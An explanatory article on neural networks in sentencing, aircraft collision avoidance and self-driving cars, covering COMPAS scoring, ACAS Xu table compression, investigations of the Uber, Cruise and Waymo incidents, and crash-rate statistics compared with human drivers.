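# Neural Networks in Criminal Sentencing, Self-Driving Cars and Aircraft Collision Avoidance

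## What is deployed in each of the three fields

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a computer sets by working through examples, so nobody writes the network's behaviour down rule by rule. Engineers use neural networks to recognise images, translate text and control machines. Some of these uses are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can kill or injure someone or, in a wider sense that includes the courts, wrongly deprive a person of liberty. Research papers on the reliability of neural networks often open with a list of safety-critical uses, which tends to include criminal sentencing, self-driving cars and aircraft collision avoidance.

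In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) list all three fields in their opening paragraph, alongside drug discovery, robots and drones, and warn that neural networks "may behave erratically in the wild". Erratic behaviour here means giving a wrong output, or giving sharply different outputs for inputs that a competent person would treat alike. A reader could easily conclude from this list that neural networks already do all of these jobs.

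The citations behind the list are more mixed. For sentencing, Baluta and colleagues cite Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), the vendor's FAQ for agencies inquiring about its COMPAS risk assessment. The FAQ does not describe a neural network. For cars, they cite *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016), which describes a prototype that steered a test car for the chip company NVIDIA. For aircraft, they cite a 2016 conference paper that proposes compressing the tables of a collision avoidance system, ACAS Xu, to save memory. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, who co-wrote that paper, later set out a method of this kind at length in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018).

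### How a neural network computes

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a simple function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which lets a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. With two inputs:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

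In this invented example, a neuron's output should rise as another aircraft becomes more threatening. Its inputs are the closing speed in hundreds of feet per second, with a weight of 0.8, and the distance in thousands of feet, with a weight of −0.3. Its bias is −0.5, and it outputs the weighted sum plus the bias, or 0 if that total is negative. For an aircraft closing at 400 feet per second from 6,000 feet away, the output is 0.8 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 − 0.5 = 0.9. At the same speed from 10,000 feet away, the total is −0.3, so the output is 0.

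A network stacks many such neurons in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Without the ReLU, any number of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the network could draw only straight boundaries between answers. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) examines ACAS Xu networks with five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons and five outputs. There are 45 networks, each with 13,305 weights and biases.

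Training sets these values. As Julian and colleagues explain, the weights start out random and the network performs poorly. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, and the computer adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. Suppose the output for the intruder at 6,000 feet should be 1.2 instead of 0.9. One correction (squared error, step size 0.005) changes the weights to 0.812 and −0.282 and the bias to −0.497, which raises the output to 1.059, about halfway to the target. The same correction also changes the output for other cases. For an intruder at 9,000 feet with the same closing speed, the output rises from 0 to 0.213.

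Bojarski and colleagues trained their steering network on about 72 hours of human driving. The network took in a camera image and produced a steering command. The training software compared that command with the human driver's and adjusted the network's roughly 250,000 parameters to reduce the difference. They mainly wanted to avoid writing "if, then, else" rules about lane markings, guard rails and other cars.

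This saves a great deal of labour, but safety engineers rely on being able to read the code that carries out each requirement. An ordinary program has specific lines of code for a requirement such as "do not advise a left turn when an intruder is close on the left". In a trained network, no particular weight corresponds to the requirement, because every weight contributes to many answers. Bojarski and colleagues could not draw a clean line between the parts of their network that pick out features of the road and the parts that steer. The difficulty has been most acute in aviation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between the trial-and-error way engineers develop networks and standards such as DO-178C, for airborne software, which call for documents and approvals at each phase of development.

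### COMPAS is a weighted questionnaire

Agencies use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to estimate how likely a person is to offend again. Northpointe, now part of Equivant, first developed it in 1998. It reaches sentencing through presentence investigation reports, which give judges background information. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017) is a manual for the staff who prepare these reports.

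Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives the form of the calculation. The violence score takes five inputs: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, problems with work and education, and history of non-compliance (with probation, for instance). The software multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, except for the two age terms, which it subtracts. A single neuron also begins with a weighted sum, but COMPAS applies no ReLU to it and has no further layers. The software then ranks the total against a reference group of offenders and reports a decile from 1 to 10, where 8 and above usually counts as high.

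Age strongly affects the violence risk score. The guide gives the example of a man of 51, first arrested at 33, who scores in the top tenth for past violence. His violence risk score is only 3, but it would be 8 if he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16. A probation officer can see why the scores differ, whether or not age is a fair basis for treating people differently.

Independent analysis supports the vendor's description on the main point, though not in every detail. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) remark that COMPAS has been so prominent in debates about machine learning that people forget it is not a modern machine-learning method. The software condenses 137 questionnaire variables into subscales before the final sum. They also tested the published formula on data from Broward County, Florida. If the score fell in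 a straight line with age, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line. Instead, the lowest general scores fell by about 0.056 for each year of age up to 33, but by only 0.021 a year after 50.

The documentation may therefore be incomplete, and outsiders cannot check because Northpointe keeps its calculations secret. Even so, the formula that Rudin and colleagues reconstructed is a sum with one term per input. Equivant has since moved further toward additive scoring, and its *Risk Needs Assessments* advertises the scoring of a revised version, COMPAS-R, as "point-additive". Outsiders could check COMPAS if its calculations were published, but publishing a neural network's weights would not make them readable.

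None of this proves that no court anywhere uses a neural network. It does mean that the usual citation gives no evidence of one.

### Aircraft use tables, which networks might replace

ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems. Its designers intend ACAS Xa to replace TCAS II, the existing system for crewed aircraft, while ACAS Xu is for drones. The horizontal part of ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories, or instructions: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn by 3 degrees a second.

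The standard logic for aircraft collision avoidance contains no neural network. It uses lookup tables that designers computed in advance, which store a score for each of the five advisories at every point on a grid of input values. In flight, the system measures the encounter (distance, angles, speeds and so on), finds the nearest grid point and issues the advisory with the best score. Boniol and colleagues describe these certified tables as the exact decision logic used in operation, and neural networks as an approximation that researchers have proposed to save memory.

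The horizontal table in Julian and colleagues' work holds 600 million numbers and takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after its designers reduced it by a factor of 180. Their neural network needs 2.4 megabytes, which is well under the limit of about 120 megabytes that they consider practical for older avionics.

A network saves memory but does not match the table exactly. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables point by point. The networks matched the table in 92 to 99 per cent of cases where it had "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of cases where it called for a turn. Some of those mismatches may be mild, such as a weak left in place of a strong left, and Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94 per cent agreement on turns for a network of their own. The weakness is still in the worst place, because an average over all states includes many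 where no turn is necessary, which hides the low agreement on turns. Boniol and colleagues propose another way to save memory, a compressed format called a binary decision diagram, which reproduces every advisory in the table exactly.

### Cars do run neural networks

NVIDIA's 2016 prototype did less than today's driverless taxis. It controlled only the steering, and NVIDIA trained it only to follow a lane. The car industry has since moved toward using neural networks for driving, as the prototype did.

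Driving software must perceive the car's surroundings, predict what other road users will do, and plan a path. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, now uses neural networks in all three tasks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, that underlies the driving software, the simulator that tests it and the "Critic" that evaluates it. In TWIML AI's *Waymo's Foundation Model for Autonomous Driving with Drago Anguelov*, the company's head of AI foundations discusses large-scale machine learning for perception, planning and simulation, using cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light).

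Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that Waymo depends far less on handwritten rules than many people believe. It cites EMMA, a Waymo research model that turns raw camera data directly into planned paths. Waymo (2026) has also introduced a generative model that produces artificial camera and lidar images for simulated driving. Neural networks therefore produce some of the evidence about how the car performs, as well as doing some of the driving, and errors in the simulation could hide mistakes the car would make on the road.

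Tesla has gone furthest towards the end-to-end design, in which one network runs from camera images to driving commands. According to Fortune (2025), the company replaced its handwritten driving commands with a fully end-to-end network at the end of September 2024, after doing so for city driving earlier that year. In Tesla North's *Tesla AI Chief* (2026), Tesla's head of AI argues that cameras already capture enough information to drive and that the remaining problem is extracting it. The same article describes plans for a production car, the Cybercab, with no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger could not steer to correct the car's mistakes.

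### What an error costs

The three fields differ as much in the consequences of an error as in the technology.

| | Self-driving car | Aircraft collision avoidance | Sentencing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time scale | Seconds to a crash | Under a minute to a collision | Months or years in prison |
| Who suffers | Occupants and other road users | People aboard both aircraft, and sometimes on the ground | The defendant, or the victim of someone wrongly released |
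| Is the error visible? | A crash is; a lucky escape may not be | A collision is; a poor advisory may pass unnoticed | Often not |
| Can anyone undo it? | Only before impact | Only with a prompt counter-manoeuvre | In part: a court can shorten a sentence but cannot give back time served |

Human supervision is of limited help in a self-driving car. In their calculations, Bojarski and colleagues allowed six seconds for a person to retake control, re-centre the car and restart the self-steering. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 570 feet in that time.

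Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each close a nautical mile every four seconds, so ten miles of separation last 40 seconds. A wrong advisory from a collision avoidance system can be worse than none. Christensen and colleagues point out that it could send an aircraft towards the intruder and cause a near mid-air collision, usually defined in simulation as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. After ten seconds of a strong turn in the wrong direction, an aircraft is 30 degrees off its original heading and needs ten more seconds just to turn back.

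A wrong risk score takes effect slowly, through other people's decisions. Northpointe describes COMPAS as decision support and expects staff to override it in 8 to 15 per cent of cases. There is time to catch a mistake, but often nothing draws attention to it. When a court imprisons someone who would not have offended again, no later event exposes the error. A later crime can expose a mistaken release. Rudin and colleagues mention a case, involving another scoring system, in which a data error led to the release of someone who committed a murder while on bail. The public will therefore tend to remember mistaken releases more than mistaken imprisonments. Rudin and colleagues also point to documented cases in which incorrect criminal records produced incorrect COMPAS scores, and the people scored had no way to correct them after the decision.

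### The vocabulary of assurance

In engineering, a system's assurance is the evidence and argument that it is safe enough for a stated use. This includes two kinds of checking that people often confuse. Verification means checking whether the system meets its written specification, while validation means checking whether it does what people need in real use. A risk score, for example, needs to predict the outcome in the population on which officials use it.

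Northpointe's FAQ describes both verification and validation of COMPAS. The company verified the software by recalculating COMPAS scores in a separate statistics package and comparing them with its own software's output. A useless formula would pass that test if the software computed it correctly. For validation, Northpointe checked the general recidivism score against later offences in 2,328 probation and presentence cases.

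The operational design domain is the set of conditions (places, speeds, weather, traffic) in which designers intend a system to work. Evidence gathered under those conditions does not automatically apply outside them. Bojarski and colleagues' car steered itself about 98 per cent of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, but that figure excludes lane changes and turns from one road to another.

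A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Christensen and colleagues describe one that earlier researchers drew up for a version of ACAS Xu that combines a neural network with parts of the original table. The safety case uses the original table as the specification, so engineers can check the combined system against it exhaustively. There is no comparable table of correct answers for driving across a city.

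## What investigators found after self-driving car failures

There is no table of correct answers to check a driverless car against, so outsiders learn much of what they know about how these cars fail from investigations afterward. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and investigates possible defects. A company that recalls a vehicle files a report with NHTSA describing the fault, even if it is only in the software.

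An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. When its perception, prediction or planning fails, a person in the car or a remote operator may be able to step in. The cars record enough data for investigators to often work out where the failure began.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

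The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It treated "other" objects as stationary. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept recognising them as pedestrians.

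The woman was walking from left to right across the road. The car was in the right lane, travelling at about 44 mph, or 65 feet a second.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | None |
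| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

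The system tracked the woman until the crash, but each time it reclassified her, it treated her as a new object with no tracking history. About 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking.

Uber's engineers had also restricted how the car could brake. They defined an emergency as a situation that called for deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or for braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The engineers added this delay because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the car would brake to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually,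 even though braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered at least as much as the one-second delay. At that limit, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Based on a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, if the car had started braking at once within its limits, it would probably still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, instead of 39 mph. To avoid the crash, the software would have had to recognise the danger earlier or brake much harder.

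The Volvo's own emergency braking system could have braked harder. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, with its system starting to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to get past, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, which favours its product. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

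Uber had arranged for Volvo's system to switch off whenever Uber's was driving. The two companies said this was because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from both systems. They solved both problems after the crash.

#### The safety driver

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before impact. Braking tests at the site suggest that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully about two seconds before impact.

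The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. The records arguably support placing more of the blame on Uber. Its software recognised the emergency 0.8 seconds after the last moment a driver could have stopped, and it took another second to alert the operator, who was the main safeguard, so the warning came too late to be useful.

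Uber also had reason to know that operators were not always watching. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, even though it checked in-car videos only occasionally. In the autumn of 2017, it cut from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

#### Network error and design error

Trained networks are typically used to label objects, and the software's changing labels for a woman walking across the road are a clear example of erratic behaviour. But people chose to have the software discard her earlier positions, not predict that pedestrians might cross mid-block, and delay and limit braking. They also chose to switch off the car's factory system. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it could have detected something moving steadily into the car's lane, regardless of the label.

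The NTSB expected a system under development to misclassify objects and faulted Uber mainly for not planning for such errors. Uber's cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for these crossings, but its software did not account for them.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and to allow for people crossing mid-block. It also dropped the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that Uber fixed those faults, but its engineers already knew what had gone wrong in Tempe, so the simulation doesn't show much about how the software would handle another unfamiliar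 situation.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and then a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit her too. The taxi stopped, then started moving again and dragged her 20 feet while she was stuck underneath, according to Luu's notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation. She survived with serious injuries.

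Cruise had hired Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Koopman (2024), a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, draws on both reports in an analysis of the accident. Exponent's report is 86 pages long, with some parts blacked out.

Exponent found that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the human-driven car hit her, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The errors that led to the dragging concerned the taxi's own collision with her. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the software failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of the taxi had hit her and was wrong about the taxi's position. As a result, the taxi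 kept driving instead of making an emergency stop.

The Cruise car was pulling over. That is sensible after a minor scrape, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard, but with a person underneath it was about the worst thing the car could do. A human driver who had just hit someone and could no longer see them would have a strong reason to stay put and get out to look. Cruise's software had lost track of a person it had been following moments before, and that alone should have kept the car still.

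#### What Cruise told the regulator

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the DMV's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports Quinn Emanuel's finding that Cruise tried to send regulators a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but that they received only part of it because of "internet connectivity issues". A bad connection may explain the incomplete video, but not why nobody at the meeting told the DMV about the dragging.

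The investigation also had limits. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at General Motors.

Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). The technical fault had injured one person. Regulators also lost trust in Cruise because its disclosure was incomplete. They depend on companies for much of the evidence because the companies own the recordings.

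### Waymo and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around it. Drivers must wait when a school bus stops for children, flashes its red lights and swings out its stop sign. The car passed in front of the bus near the children, then went down the other side past the extended stop sign. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

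NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation for why its cars sometimes failed to wait for school buses. The company had designed the cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This design had not caused the failures before a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and a car waiting for a school bus then sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

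So a change to one part of the software broke a behaviour that depended on it. Miles driven before a software change are therefore limited evidence of how the cars will behave after it. When NHTSA opened the investigation, it noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, but the cars had driven those miles before the faulty release existed.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and installed new software in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December, the company formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

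The school district in Austin, Texas, had meanwhile recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. It asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so or planned to. Koopman reports in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused, and asks what rule a company should follow when it has proof that its cars are breaking traffic law. Koopman notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

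According to The Robot Report, the district's letter described one car that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 cases came after Waymo had assured the district that it had issued a software update. The update took nearly two weeks to reach the whole fleet, so some of those cars may still have been running the old version, but that delay cannot explain what happened in January.

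#### The remote assistant's answer

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students. The car was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It then sent a question to a remote assistant, an employee who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, but the car drove past.

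Waymo's car had stopped correctly, but it started moving again because a remote assistant more than a thousand miles away gave the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant made that error. Uber's operator, by contrast, could have seen the danger directly if she had looked up.

The design of the exchange deserves as much attention as the assistant's mistake. The wrong "No" sent the car past a bus that was loading children, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have meant a short wait. Because the consequences are so unequal, one person's "No" is a weak reason to drive on, especially when the car is already stopped and can safely wait until the bus leaves.

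Five human drivers also passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. This weakens any claim that driverless cars are unusually bad around school buses, but it does not excuse the failure, because one faulty software release can introduce the same error into thousands of cars at once.

#### Whether the recall worked

Waymo's recall fixed the software's tendency to move out of a bus's way, but even a perfect fix might not have prevented the January incident, which had a different immediate cause. Another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote assistants.

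In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) also reports that NHTSA wants to know whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

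Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but doesn't show that the problem is over. Police can issue a citation only if someone notices the violation, and the period includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses run.

### Roadworks, floodwater and a child near a school

In spring 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. The company stopped freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. According to its filing with NHTSA (2026), it began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

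On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that another Waymo car tried the next day to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety".

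The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo has also suspended freeway rides in other states, though it is still testing there with specialists at the wheel. It says the incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, but people work on foot in construction zones, and the cars were still entering them after Waymo had taken corrective action.

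NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a separate recall over floodwater. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed down and drove in instead of stopping. Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles. Its interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, but did not make them stop for such water. This narrowed the system's operational design domain. The restriction is quick to apply and probably effective, provided that Waymo can predict where flooding will occur.

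On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. It is harder to say that anything malfunctioned in this case. According to preliminary facts in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, emerging from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph where the limit was 25. It braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost immediately. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

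It is hard to say whether 17 mph was already too fast. The car was about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. When NHTSA (2026) opened its investigation, it noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful driver might have slowed down because of these before the child appeared. No sensor can detect what is hidden behind an SUV, so the car's speed has to allow for what may be there.

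### Why a case cannot give a rate

Investigations are good at showing how a failure happened. In Tempe, investigators traced a death to particular rules in the software, which Uber then changed. Investigations are much less useful for estimating how often failures happen, partly because some failures are more likely to be discovered than others. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media. In Austin, the bus that the Waymo car passed on 12 January had exterior cameras to record such violations. A district without such cameras would probably report fewer violations even if Waymo's cars behaved the same way.

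Investigators also cannot turn the 19 violations in Austin into a rate without knowing how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus and waited properly. NHTSA reasoned from Waymo's mileage, then about two million miles a week, that other incidents like the one in Atlanta had probably happened already. That was a sound reason to investigate, but it did not establish a rate. The opening of an investigation does not establish one either. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) mentions that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin, and a day of service is far too little to establish how often a car fails.

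Incident totals can hide software faults. Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. Someone who saw only those figures might have concluded that other drivers were the main problem, and would not have learned that the software could not anticipate a person crossing mid-block. Totals also grow with the fleet. The Los Angeles Times found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, although its crash rate per million miles was falling.

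## Crash rates of driverless cars compared with human drivers

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. In the United States, companies that run driverless cars must report their crashes to NHTSA, but not their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so most of what outsiders know about crash rates concerns Waymo. Its cars have now driven far enough to support firm conclusions about injuries, but not about deaths, which are much rarer.

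### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher.

Suppose the cars have not killed anyone so far. If their true death rate is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is very close to e^(−rn). To have 95 per cent confidence that the cars are no worse than human drivers, n must be large enough that cars with the human death rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. That happens when rn = 2.996, so:

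n = 2.996 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A death along the way increases the distance. Kalra and Paddock also give a formula that allows for failures. These figures use a standard approximation to it:

| Deaths so far | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
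| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

Cars with half the human death rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so a good fleet can easily fail this test. Showing that driverless cars are modestly safer than human drivers takes even more driving. If their death rate were 20 per cent lower, they would need about 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference, and they would need 215 billion if it were 5 per cent lower.

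Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. By the same method, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet was no worse than the national average of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

All of this assumes that the death rate stays the same as the miles add up, but a software update can change it. Most updates probably have little effect, so ignoring the earlier miles would be excessive, but the formula doesn't show how much weight to give them. Restarting the count after an update would be slow even for Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's driverless mileage in four cities at 170.7 million by the end of 2025. By June 2026, the total in the same cities was about 263 million. At that pace, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for about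 18 months to drive 275 million miles.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles, driven up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it does not measure how the cars handle freeway construction zones.

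| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. A rough calculation from these counts, which treats the human rate as exact, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 85 to 99 per cent for the reduction in these crashes. The interval for crashes with any injury is narrower, 79 to 85 per cent, because Waymo's cars had more of them, about 180.

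*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed version of this analysis and covers 56.7 million miles. In its summary, Waymo reports 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmarks, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. After the mileage had grown nearly fivefold, to 271.3 million, and the service had spread to more streets, the reductions were 93, 86 and 96 per cent.

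Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes. Its cars had 88 rear-end crashes with an injury, while human drivers would have had 169. Those 88 were about half of all injury crashes involving Waymo's cars. In most rear-end crashes, someone else hits the driverless car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which requires no mileage data and so can include every company. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars from behind about eight times as often as the reverse.

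### An independent count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers. It uses crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Many of these describe trivial events that a human driver would never report, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, which left 736. From the companies' descriptions, they judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have called the police in 22 per cent of these.

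Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that figure is unreliable because it comes from only two crashes in about half a million miles.

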